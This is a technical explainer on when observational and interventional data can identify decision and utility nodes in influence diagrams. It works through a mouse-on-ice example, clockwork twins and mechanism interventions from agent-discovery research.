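# Identifying decision and utility nodes from observational and interventional data

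## Influence diagrams and what identification means

An influence diagram is a causal diagram of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables and its arrows show influence. Some variables are labelled as decisions and some as utilities, which represent what the decision-maker wants. The rest are chance variables, which nobody chooses to optimise anything. Whoever draws the diagram usually knows which label each variable should have. Identifying decision and utility nodes means starting with data on unlabelled variables and working out which labels the data justify.

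Seeing a system behave optimally in one environment does not show whether it chose that behaviour for its consequences. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Both are optimal for something. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew, it would probably change the price, but the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. This difference matters in AI safety, where researchers use influence diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often just assume the diagram, and mislabelling a node can then lead to a wrong safety analysis.

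### Causal models

In a causal graph, an arrow from W to V means that V depends directly on W. For altitude A and air temperature T, the graph is A → T. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a noise term. It also adds a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are the only source of randomness. With A in kilometres and T in degrees Celsius, the equation for temperature might be T = 15 − 6.5A + E, where the noise term E represents the weather.

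A do-intervention, written do(T = 20), replaces the equation for T with the constant 20 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting a variable differs from observing it. A hiker who reads 20 degrees off a thermometer can infer that she is probably not very high up. If she heats a mountain hut to 20 degrees, she can infer nothing about her altitude from the reading. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different equation instead of a constant. If the hut is insulated, for example, its temperature still depends on altitude, but less.

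### Decisions, utilities and information

Howard and Matheson described single-agent influence diagrams in 1984, and Koller and Milch extended them to several agents in 2001. The diagrams usually show chance nodes as ovals or circles, decision nodes as rectangles and utility nodes as diamonds. In the multi-agent form, each decision or utility node belongs to a particular agent, and an agent's total payoff is the sum of the values of its utility nodes.

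*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then decides whether to offer the worker a job. The worker's temperament is a chance node, and the worker's and firm's choices are decision nodes. The worker's utility node adds 5 for a job offer and subtracts 1 if a hard worker goes to university or 2 if a lazy one does. The firm's utility node is 3 if it hires a hard worker, −2 if it hires a lazy one and −1 if it turns a hard worker away.

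Arrows into a decision node are information edges, which come from variables whose values are available when the agent decides. The hiring system observes whether the worker went to university, so an arrow runs from university to the job offer. It cannot observe temperament, so there is no arrow from temperament. If there were one, the firm would hire the hard workers, and a degree would have a cost but no benefit.

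Papers differ on whether utility nodes can have outgoing arrows. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) forbids them, on the grounds that utility nodes represent payoffs and not the state of the game. The definition that Kenton and colleagues use allows them, so a variable that an agent values for its own sake can also affect other variables. This makes identification harder, because a variable in the middle of a causal chain might be a goal or only a means to one.

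A decision rule maps the available information to a choice, or to probabilities of choices. "Offer a job exactly when the worker has a degree" is a decision rule for the hiring system. The diagram does not specify these rules. It gives an equation or a probability table for each chance and utility node, but only the options and information edges for each decision node.

Fill in the blanks, and what remains is an ordinary causal model. For a full set of decision rules π, the joint distribution over chance variables x, decisions d and utilities u is

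Pr^π(x, d, u) = ∏ Pr(v | pa_V) × ∏ π_D(d | pa_D)

where the Pr factors cover the chance and utility nodes, the π factors cover the decision nodes, and pa stands for the values of a node's parents. Every factor is the same sort of object, a conditional probability of one variable given its parents. Someone who receives only the finished model finds no mark on the factors that an agent supplied.

### Best responses

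The usual assumption is that agents choose their decision rules to maximise expected utility. A best response is a decision rule that gives an agent the highest possible expected utility when the other agents' rules are fixed. When all agents play best responses to one another, their rules form a Nash equilibrium.

In an example from Hammond and colleagues, two robots work in a warehouse. Robot one moves quickly or slowly, and a quick move breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees robot one's speed and then decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs any damage but lowers robot two's utility by 1, and robot two gets a utility of 6 if nothing is broken at the end. After a quick move, patrolling therefore has an expected utility of 6 − 1 = 5, and staying put has an expected utility of 6 × 2/3 = 4. After a slow move nothing is broken, so patrolling gives 5 and staying put gives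 6.

Suppose robot two always patrols. Patrols obstruct robot one half the time, but it still does better by moving quickly than slowly. As long as robot one moves quickly, robot two does at least as well by always patrolling as by following any other rule. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though robot two would do worse by patrolling than by not patrolling if robot one moved slowly. Game theorists call such a plan a non-credible threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes it by requiring best responses in every subgame (roughly, every part of the game that one can solve on its own), including those that play never reaches. The rule "patrol only after a quick move" meets this requirement. Robot one then expects a payoff of 2 at either speed, so moving quickly is still a best response.

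Someone watching the warehouse could not tell these two equilibria apart, because in both of them robot one always moves quickly and robot two always patrols. To find out which rule robot two has, the observer would have to make robot one move slowly, with robot two's rule already in place, and see what robot two does.

### Identifiability

A feature of a model is identifiable if it is the same in every model compatible with the stated data and assumptions. Watching the robots is not enough to identify robot two's rule, but the rule becomes identifiable once somebody can set robot one's speed.

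*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) gives the standard definition for the case where the feature is the effect of setting one variable on another. The effect is identifiable, for a given graph and set of observed variables, if any two models on that graph which agree on the observed distribution (with no zero probabilities in it) also agree on the effect. To show that it is unidentifiable, one pair of models suffices, provided they match on the data and differ on the effect. The same recipe works for other features. Write Data(M) for everything an investigator could learn from model M with unlimited samples. Then a feature f is identifiable within a class of models when

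Data(M₁) = Data(M₂) implies f(M₁) = f(M₂)

for every M₁ and M₂ in the class. If Data(M) is just the joint distribution over the observed variables, two models with the same Data are observationally equivalent.

The answer can depend on the kind of data. Any joint distribution of altitude and temperature factorises as both Pr(A)Pr(T | A) and Pr(T)Pr(A | T), so observations fit A → T and T → A equally well. If heating the air does not change the altitude, T → A is ruled out. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) describes it as a central result of causal inference that observational data generally leave some of the causal structure undetermined, and that interventions can reduce or remove the ambiguity. When the system includes agents, the timing of the intervention also matters. An experimenter can set a variable after the decision rules are in place, as with the robots, or can change how a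 variable depends on its parents early enough for agents to adapt.

The answer can also depend on the class of models. *Identifiability of causal graphs under nonadditive conditionally parametric causal models* (2023) calls a graph X₁ → X₂ identifiable if no model in the assumed family with the arrow reversed generates the same distribution. If the family is narrow enough, observations alone can determine the direction, but the conclusion then depends on the restriction being correct. For agents, the most important restriction is probably the one on their utility functions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that if any utility function is allowed, then any mechanism variable (an added variable that specifies how an ordinary one depends on its parents) can be viewed as an agent. For example, the rock in the pipe behaves optimally if its utility is 1 for lying still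 and 0 for everything else.

Identification can only get easier as data is added and harder as the class of models widens. Kenton and colleagues assume access to the experiments they need, which they say makes the identification question trivial. They leave the question of when observation alone could reveal an agent to future work.

### Four targets

"Identifying the influence diagram" can mean several things, and data that settle one of them may leave the others open.

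A variable's *node type* is whether it is a decision, a utility or a chance variable. Identifying it means determining, for example, whether the worker chose university to get a job or would have gone regardless, like everyone in the family, and whether the firm wants hard workers in themselves or only for the profit they bring.

The *utility function* gives the value of each outcome to an agent. One can know that the worker cares about the job offer without knowing that the offer is worth 5 to them and that a degree lowers their payoff by 1 or 2. Choices alone will not determine these numbers, because doubling all of the worker's payoffs does not change any best response. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* uses no utility nodes. It treats utilities as functions of the other variables, because an outcome is part of an agent's utility, not a cause of it. The task is then to find which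 variables enter the function.

*Information edges* show what an agent knows when it decides, which is easy to confuse with what it uses. A hiring system that has data on temperament but ignores it behaves just like one without that data.

Information only partly determines *move order*, the timing of decisions. An information edge implies an order, because an agent cannot see something that has not happened yet, but a missing edge implies nothing about order. For example, if two people submit sealed bids, one on Monday and one on Tuesday, swapping the days does not change the game. When Hammond and colleagues convert a diagram into a game tree, which lists the moves in sequence, they get one tree for each ordering that the arrows permit.

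### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' smallest example has all the parts needed to test an identification method. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and picks a direction D, with D = 1 for right and D = 0 for left. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position X equals D with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. Cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets U = 1 if it finds the cheese and U = 0 if not, so U equals X with probability q and 1 − X with probability 1 − q. The graph is D → X → U, where D is a decision node, X a chance node and U a utility node. No information edge runs into D, because the mouse cannot see where the cheese is in any particular run, though it knows p and q.

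If the mouse picks right, it finds cheese either by going where it meant to go with the cheese on the right, or by slipping with the cheese on the left:

Pr(U = 1 | do(D = 1)) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If it picks left, the two ways are slipping right to cheese on the right, and reaching the left square with the cheese there:

Pr(U = 1 | do(D = 0)) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This difference is positive when p and q lie on the same side of 0.5, making D = 1 optimal, and negative when they lie on opposite sides, making D = 0 optimal. If either is exactly 0.5, both directions are equally good for the mouse. Randomising never beats choosing the better direction, since it only averages the two probabilities.

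| p (mouse goes where it means to) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if D = 1 | Chance of cheese if D = 0 | Optimal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the bottom row, the mouse should pick right even though the cheese is mostly on the left, because the ice is so slippery that picking right is the best way to end up on the left.

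The optimal rule is the same for every mouse that prefers cheese to no cheese, however large the reward. If finding the cheese were worth u₁ and missing it u₀, the difference would be (u₁ − u₀)(2p − 1)(2q − 1), and its sign would depend only on p and q whenever u₁ > u₀.

At the original settings, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the mouse always goes right and finds the cheese in 70% of runs, the same rate as a clockwork mouse that can only turn right.

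## Why observed behaviour cannot separate a decision from a fixed process

The mouse and the clockwork mouse have the same joint distribution over D, X and U, so even unlimited recordings of these variables would not distinguish them. Both have D = 1 in every run, both slip a quarter of the time, and for both the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Each ends up on the right with the cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of runs and on the right without it in 7.5%. Each slips left and finds the cheese in 2.5% of runs, and slips left and misses it in 22.5%.

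Every influence diagram has a clockwork twin of this kind, and the proof takes one line.

### Turning decisions into chance nodes

Take any influence diagram M with decision rules π, and build a second model M′ with the same variables and arrows but no decisions or utilities. The chance nodes keep their conditional probabilities. So do the utility nodes, which become ordinary chance nodes. Each decision node D also becomes a chance node, with its decision rule as its conditional distribution:

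Pr′(d | pa_D) = π_D(d | pa_D)

The joint distribution of M′ is then

Pr′(x, d, u) = ∏ Pr(v | pa_V) × ∏ Pr′(d | pa_D) = ∏ Pr(v | pa_V) × ∏ π_D(d | pa_D) = Pr^π(x, d, u)

M and M′ produce the same observational data but have different node types, so observational data cannot identify node types. The argument holds for any number of agents and any decision rules, including random or suboptimal ones.

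Some researchers make this conversion on purpose, because software for Bayesian networks (graphs with a conditional distribution for each variable given its parents) has no decision nodes. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes one way to do it. Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, start by giving every option at a decision node the same probability. They also replace the value of the outcome with a variable that is either 0 or 1, and is more likely to be 1 the better the outcome. The best option is then the one that is most probable given that this variable is 1. For the mouse, equal probabilities for left and right give

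Pr(D = 1 | U = 1) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.70

so the mouse should go right. Shachter and Peot then overwrite the equal probabilities with the optimal rule, and in the finished network D equals 1 with certainty, exactly as for the clockwork mouse. Whoever runs the procedure has to know that D is the decision, in order to know which probabilities to overwrite, but the finished network contains no record of it.

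### Experiments on the variables

Setting variables by hand does not help either, as long as the decision rules are already in place. The intervention do(Y = y) removes the factors for the variables in Y and leaves the others alone:

Pr(v | do(Y = y)) = ∏ Pr(v | pa_V), taken over the variables outside Y

for outcomes in which Y = y, and zero for all other outcomes. Every factor left in the product is the same in M and M′, so the two models predict the same result. This holds whichever variables the experimenter sets, including the decision nodes themselves, and however many she sets at once. Soft interventions do no better, since the same new factor goes into both models.

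Kenton and colleagues illustrate the timing condition with repeated trials. The mouse learns from earlier trials and settles on a rule. The experimenter then interferes with one later trial. The mouse can only learn from trials that are already over, so it uses the old rule. If she changed the ice in every trial and let the mouse learn, the two mice could behave differently, but her change would no longer be an object-level intervention.

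| What the experimenter does | Calculation | Chance of cheese, mouse | Chance of cheese, clockwork mouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only watches | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Points it left, do(D = 0) | 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Puts it on the left square, do(X = 0) | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Puts it on the right square, do(X = 1) | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The intervention do(X = 0) puts the mouse on the left square after it has already chosen to go right. It gets the cheese only if the cheese is on the left, which happens in 10% of runs, and its wish for cheese makes no difference.

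Counterfactuals do not separate the two models either. For example, we might ask whether the mouse would have found the cheese in a particular run if it had gone left. In a structural causal model, we answer this by holding the noise terms at the values they had in that run. The answer is the same in M′ as in M if M′ has the same equation and noise term for each decision, not just the same probabilities.

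In the warehouse, object-level experiments that set robot one's speed can still reveal which rule robot two follows, but a fixed process can follow the same rule. If robot two patrols only after robot one moves quickly, a motor wired to a speed sensor could do the same. Responding to its surroundings is therefore not enough to make something a decision-maker. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the classic example of a thermostat, which adjusts its output as conditions change, though most people would hesitate to call it a true agent.

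### Turning chance nodes into decisions

A chance node can also be relabelled as a decision node, using the construction that made the rock in the pipe optimal. Suppose a chance node D is a function f of its parents. Add a utility node U* with arrows from D and from D's parents, and let U* = 1 if D = f(pa_D) and U* = 0 otherwise. If we now treat D as a decision node that observes its parents, f is the only rule that is optimal in every situation. The clockwork mouse, for example, can be modelled as an agent that gets utility from turning right and none from cheese. Because U* has no outgoing arrows, hiding it does not change the distribution of the other variables or the results of experiments on them.

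Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the same device. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy (a choice of action for each state). They then give three pairs that produce any policy one likes:

- The reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
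- The reward is −1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The reward is always 0, and the planner returns this policy whatever the reward is.

The last of these three pairs is effectively a fixed process. All three perfectly fit a complete record of what someone does in every state. A reward for doing whatever one does seems contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out, because a short program can construct each pair from the policy.

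When the rule for X is random, as with the ice's 75–25 split, calling X a decision requires a utility that makes the rule optimal. An agent that maximises expected utility randomises only between options with equal expected utility, so U* must be the same for both squares. In general, one can set U* to 1 for every option the rule sometimes picks and 0 for every option it never picks. This makes the rule optimal, but it does the same for any other rule that picks only from those options, so U* cannot explain why the split is 75–25 rather than 50–50.

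One way to account for the randomness is to write X as a function of D and a noise term E. If the decision-maker can see E, its rule is no longer random, and the construction for deterministic rules makes that rule the only optimal one. However, this adds a hidden information edge. Another way is to relax optimality. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a common assumption called noisy rationality, under which people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under that assumption, the utility log Pr(x | d) reproduces the ice's behaviour exactly. This utility is about −0.29 for the intended square and −1.39 for the opposite one, and the exponentials of these numbers are 0.75 and 0.25.

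In a game, other agents' incentives can explain why an agent randomises with particular probabilities. Hammond and colleagues analyse a job market in which half the workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, the hard workers go to university half the time and the lazy ones never go, while the firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of the rest. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by staying away, so they do equally well however often they go. But if hard workers as a group went more or less often, the firm would no longer be indifferent about hiring non-graduates, and this would stop being an equilibrium. This explains why they go half the time, but it is still impossible to tell them from workers who toss a coin out of habit.

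If every option has the same utility, then every rule is optimal, and any chance node counts as a decision. Shachter and Peot set this case aside because "there would be no real decision problem". This seems sensible, though it means that an agent who does not care what happens will not count as deciding anything. The exclusion blocks the simplest way of relabelling the ice as a decision, because a rule that picks each square some of the time is optimal only if the squares tie. It does not block relabelling the clockwork mouse, because the mouse's made-up utility is not constant: it is 1 for right and 0 for left.

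### Refuting and confirming optimality

All of these constructions rely on a utility that nobody can observe. If the supposed utility is a variable in the data, one can test whether D maximises it. For a given situation pa_D, work out

E[U | do(D = d), pa_D]

for each option d. If D sometimes takes an option for which this is lower than for another available option, the claim that D maximises expected U is false.

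Suppose a third mouse goes left in a fifth of its runs. It finds the cheese in 70% of its runs to the right and 30% of its runs to the left, so its overall rate is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62. Always going right would have given it a rate of 0.70, so it is not maximising its chance of finding cheese. We could not tell this from the misses alone, because even the best possible mouse misses 30% of the time. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* makes a similar point about poker, where the best player can lose through bad luck.

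The test requires runs in which D takes different values. The original mouse always goes right, so recordings of it contain no information about what happens when it goes left. Observational data in general have this problem. Suppose the investigator can see everything that the decision-maker sees. If the decision-maker takes two different options in the same situation and one is better, it is not a maximiser. If it only ever takes the best option, the data contain no alternative to compare it with, so an experimenter has to set D herself to get evidence that the option is strictly better.

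The test can also go wrong if a variable that affects both the choice and the utility is missing from the data (confounding). Shachter and Peot give the example of someone who hears a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is bad could easily be less satisfied on those days than on other days. If the forecasts are missing from the data, taking an umbrella looks like a mistake.

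Randomising the choice removes the confounding, but it may not be enough to test optimality. In the job-market equilibrium described earlier, graduates have an average payoff of 4, because only hard workers go to university. If an experimenter sent workers there at random without the firm's knowledge, half of them would be lazy, and the average would be 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Workers she kept away would average 4. If she could not see temperament, she might conclude that workers who choose university lose half a point by going, when the hard workers who choose it lose nothing. She needs to compare the options for workers who have the same information, which includes their own temperament.

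Even a sound refutation shows only that at least one of three assumptions is false: that D is a decision, that U is what the agent wants, and that the agent knows enough and plans well enough to get as much of U as possible. The mouse that goes left a fifth of the time may misjudge the ice, or may like the left square for some other reason, and in either case it is still making decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Without an assumption about how well the agent plans, therefore, no behaviour rules out any utility.

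Suppose the experimenter makes the original mouse go left many times and concludes that going right is optimal. The same test on the clockwork mouse gives the same numbers. The test shows only that the rule is optimal in one regime, where p = 0.75 and q = 0.9. Whether D is a decision depends on whether the rule would change in other regimes, which the experimenter has not tested.

A pass may still be some evidence that D adapts. The mouse has only two deterministic rules, always left and always right, so a device with a randomly chosen rule would pass half the time. With ten situations, two options in each and no ties, there are 1,024 deterministic rules and only one is optimal, so such a device would pass only 1 time in 1,024. But a thermostat has the right rule because somebody designed it that way. How much a pass should raise one's confidence that D adapts therefore depends on how common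 well-designed devices are.

### Labels and arrow directions

A better-known ambiguity concerns the direction of arrows, as with altitude and temperature. Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. The standard criterion is that they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data*). The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads. A v-structure is two arrows into the same child from parents that no arrow joins, as in D → X ← U.

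For an example with three variables, we replace the clockwork mouse with a toy that tosses a fair coin to pick D. The mouse's D never varies, so recordings of it would not even show that D and X are connected. X still matches D with probability 0.75, and U still matches X with probability 0.9. The true graph is D → X → U, but D ← X ← U and D ← X → U give the same joint distribution if the variable without parents is a fair coin toss and the two matching probabilities stay the same. For example, the probability that all three variables equal 1 is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.3375 in each graph. The graph D → X ← U is not equivalent to them, because it makes D and U independent, whereas they are correlated in the data.

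A single ordinary experiment, do(X = 0), separates the three:

| Graph | Pr(D = 1) under do(X = 0) | Pr(U = 1) under do(X = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D → X → U | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D ← X ← U | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D ← X → U | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Intervening on X affects only the variables downstream of it, which shows which way the arrows point. Some sets of experiments are less informative. In an example from Chen and colleagues, intervening on variable 1, and separately on variables 2 and 3 together, distinguishes one of three equivalent graphs from the other two but does not distinguish those two from each other.

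Suppose the experiment gives 0.50 and 0.10, which determines the arrows. D could still be a coin inside a toy, or the choice of a mouse that does not care for cheese and goes left or right on a whim. Both produce the top row of the table.

Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, study how to tell A → B from B → A when the two variables have a linear relationship and Gaussian noise. For any A → B model, they give a formula for a B → A model with exactly the same likelihood. As observations accumulate, the probabilities of the two directions settle at values that depend on the investigator's priors. Once the data also include enough interventions, the probability of the true direction approaches 1 exponentially fast. They also mention special cases in which observations are enough to identify the direction, such as linear models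 with non-Gaussian noise.

Neither remedy works for labels. The relabelled model has the same equations and noise as the original, so an assumption about their form is true of both models or of neither. Because both models assign the same probability to every observation and every result of an object-level experiment, updating by Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Someone who starts with even odds on whether she has the mouse or the clockwork mouse will still have even odds after putting it on the left square a million times.

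## Changing the environment's mechanisms

The experimenter learns more if she makes a lasting change to where the cheese is usually placed. Suppose she lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives both mice plenty of runs afterwards. The mouse learns to go left and finds cheese in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of runs, as before. The clockwork mouse still turns right and now finds cheese in only 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30% of runs.

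Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Stating this definition precisely requires a model that covers more than one regime.

### Mechanism variables

In an ordinary causal model, q is a number in the equation for U. A mechanised causal model makes q a separate variable. Each ordinary variable V, called an object-level variable, has exactly one mechanism variable Ṽ, which specifies how V depends on its parents. In the mouse's model, X̃ is p, Ũ is q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls these iciness, cheese distribution and policy.

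Once the mechanisms have their values, the object-level variables behave as they did before:

Pr(d, x, u | D̃, X̃, Ũ) = Pr(d | D̃) × Pr(x | d, X̃) × Pr(u | x, Ũ)

The new part is that arrows can also run from one mechanism variable to another. For the mouse, they run from X̃ and Ũ into D̃, because

D̃ = "right" if (2p − 1)(2q − 1) > 0, and D̃ = "left" if (2p − 1)(2q − 1) < 0

For the clockwork mouse, D̃ = "right" whatever p and q are, so no edges point into D̃. The two equations agree at p = 0.75 and q = 0.9. Intervening on D, X or U doesn't change any of the three mechanisms, so no object-level experiment at those values could distinguish the mice.

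Mechanism variables can form loops, unlike object-level variables. In the job market, the worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule, and vice versa. Such a loop can have several solutions, and if both sides play best responses, these are the game's Nash equilibria. Some arrows are unnecessary. For example, Hammond and colleagues point out that a worker who already knows the firm's hiring rule doesn't need to know the payoffs that led the firm to adopt it.

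Causal modellers usually assume no arrows between mechanisms, following the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others. For example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but the law that relates temperature to altitude is the same everywhere. Agents break this principle, since moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat arrows between mechanisms as possible signs of an agent, and use a subset of them, the terminal edges, to label decisions and utilities.

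### Before or after the rules are fixed

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if agents know about it when they choose their decision rules, and post-policy if they do not. In a mechanised model, a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism variable and a post-policy intervention sets an object-level variable.

The difference can be large. Take the job-market equilibrium in which every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Half of the workers are hard-working. Suppose a lottery sends a random half of all workers to university and keeps the rest away. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it still hires only graduates. Workers who win a place get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 on average and the others get nothing, so the workers' average is 1.75. If the firm does know, a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. Hiring someone at random is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5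 × 2 = 0.5 to the firm and turning them away is worth −0.5, so it hires everybody. The workers' average rises to 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

The lottery can also be used to test the firm. If its hiring software accepts graduates because someone once programmed it to, and nobody ever revises it, the average stays at 1.75 even after everyone at the firm knows about the lottery.

As Hammond and colleagues stress, a firm's ability to adapt depends on the information it has, not the order of events. If it hears on Monday about a lottery on Friday, it can adapt before the lottery starts. But if it never hears about the lottery and keeps no record of how its recruits turn out, it cannot adapt however long the lottery runs.

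Nobody can announce anything to a mouse, so it has to find out by repetition. In Kenton and colleagues' repeated trials, a mechanism intervention therefore applies in every run, whereas an object-level one applies only in a single run after the learning is over. The experimenter reads off D̃ by watching many runs once the mouse's behaviour has settled. (Strictly, she would need infinitely many.)

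Repetition also explains how the location of the cheese can affect the mouse's rule when the mouse picks a direction first and finds the cheese afterwards. Kenton and colleagues show this for a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The same steps work for the mouse:

1. Draw two runs separately, each with its own variables and mechanisms. The cheese distribution in run one affects whether the mouse finds cheese in run one, which affects its rule in run two.
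2. Remove the object-level variables of run one. The chain from the first cheese distribution to the second rule shrinks to a single arrow.
3. Merge the two cheese distributions into one variable Ũ, and the two rules into one variable D̃. The arrow now runs from Ũ to D̃.

After the merger, setting Ũ means setting it in both runs, and observing D̃ means observing the decision rule in run two. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is shorthand for learning from experience, so it does not imply causation backwards in time.

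This derivation also bears on an objection that Ryan Carey raised in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work. He argued that a physical system's variables do not come sorted into mechanisms and object-level variables, so one first has to know what counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the paper, replied that in a repeated game the object-level variables are enough to give a natural division. That seems right for the mouse, whose runs have an obvious beginning and end, but it helps less with a system that does everything only once.

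Roman Leventov, another commenter on Kenton and colleagues' work, objected that the method assumes mechanisms change slowly. People can abandon a policy after a single event, and other people who know this will take it into account. Suppose the mouse were clever enough to notice the experimenter tilting the floor just before one run and to change its rule at once. The experimenter would then have made a mechanism intervention when she meant to make an object-level one. She could prevent this by hiding what she does, or she could add what the mouse sees to the model as another variable, with an information edge into D.

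### Which changes are informative

Some changes to the environment don't distinguish the two mice. The table below also includes a toy that follows scent and heads for whichever side the cheese has usually been on, regardless of the ice. Each cell gives the direction taken and the chance of finding cheese.

| p | q | Mouse | Clockwork mouse | Scent follower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 |
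| 0.75 | 0.6 | right, 0.55 | right, 0.55 | right, 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | left, 0.70 | right, 0.30 | left, 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | left, 0.70 | right, 0.30 | right, 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | right, 0.70 | right, 0.70 | left, 0.30 |

Lowering q to 0.6 makes cheese harder to find, but right is still the better direction, so the mouse has no reason to act differently. Changing p to 0.25 and q to 0.1 together is a much larger change, but their effects on the better direction cancel out, so right stays optimal. The mouse and the clockwork mouse both go right and find cheese 70% of the time, so someone who ran only this experiment might conclude that the mouse was clockwork.

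An intervention can therefore distinguish an agent from a device that repeats its old rule only if it makes that rule suboptimal. Changing the environment, or even the agent's payoff, may leave the old rule optimal. If the agent acts on information, the rule must become suboptimal in a situation that actually occurs. Otherwise the agent may change its plan without changing its observed behavior.

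The scent follower passes the test with q = 0.1, because heading for the cheese is the best move when the ice is mild. It fails when p drops to 0.25. In the bottom row, where the clockwork mouse does as well as the real one, the scent follower goes the wrong way. An experiment's usefulness therefore depends on which fixed process one wants to rule out, and seeing behaviour change once does not rule out all of them. A better test changes several mechanisms, separately and together, and checks that the behaviour follows the sign of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) each time.

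Ties cause a different problem. When two rules are equally good, as at q = 0.5, a mouse might switch between them for no reason. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an agent ranks equally good rules in a fixed order and always picks the first.

### When the behaviour does not change

Suppose the experimenter lowers q to 0.1 and the animal keeps going right. The animal, like the clockwork mouse, may not be an agent, but there are at least four other explanations.

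The mouse may not know that anything has changed. If the experimenter collects the cheese in a tray and feeds it to the mouse at the end of the week, the mouse is unlikely to connect its meals with the direction it took. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are convenient subjects because they can be told about the change.

An agent may know that something has changed but not have had time to learn what to do. For example, a mouse might try each direction n times and then stick with the one that gave more cheese. When q = 0.1, going left gives cheese 70% of the time and going right 30%. With one try each, left does better only 49% of the time, and the two directions tie 42% of the time. With ten tries each, left does better 95% of the time. A mouse that never tries the left will see only that its own success rate has fallen from 70% to 30%. If it understood that there is always cheese on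 exactly one side, it could work out that the two rates add up to 100% and that left now gives 70%. Otherwise, it would have to try the left to find out.

The size of the change matters too. If q falls only to 0.49, left becomes the better direction by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the mouse would need roughly 13,500 tries each way to be 95% sure of picking left. With p = 1 and q = 0, one try each way is enough, which is one practical reason to use extreme settings. To guarantee that the method labels every variable correctly, Kenton and colleagues assume that the experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

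A mouse that has just eaten has no reason to go where the cheese is, and a hungry one may not bother for an extra percentage point. Hammond and colleagues allow for agents that accept any rule within a margin ε of the best. With ε = 0.05, a mouse would keep going right at q = 0.49, where it loses 0.01 by doing so, but not at q = 0.1, where it would lose 0.40.

The mouse may also be unable to respond, for example if a wall blocks the way left or the calculation is too hard. A mouse that understood cheese but not ice would behave exactly like the scent follower, adapting to changes in q but not in p.

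A null result is stronger evidence against an agent if an agent would have been likely to adapt. Suppose the experimenter starts with even odds that she has an agent. If an agent would have switched in 95% of experiments like hers, seeing no switch lowers that probability to 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. If it would have switched in only half of them, the probability is still one in three. Ruling out the clockwork mouse is much easier, because one lasting switch to the left is enough.

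She can also try another reward. If the animal ignores the cheese but learns to go left for water, then D is a decision, and only the guess about its purpose was wrong. To show that D is *not* a decision, she would have to rule out every outcome the animal might plausibly care about.

### The time allowed

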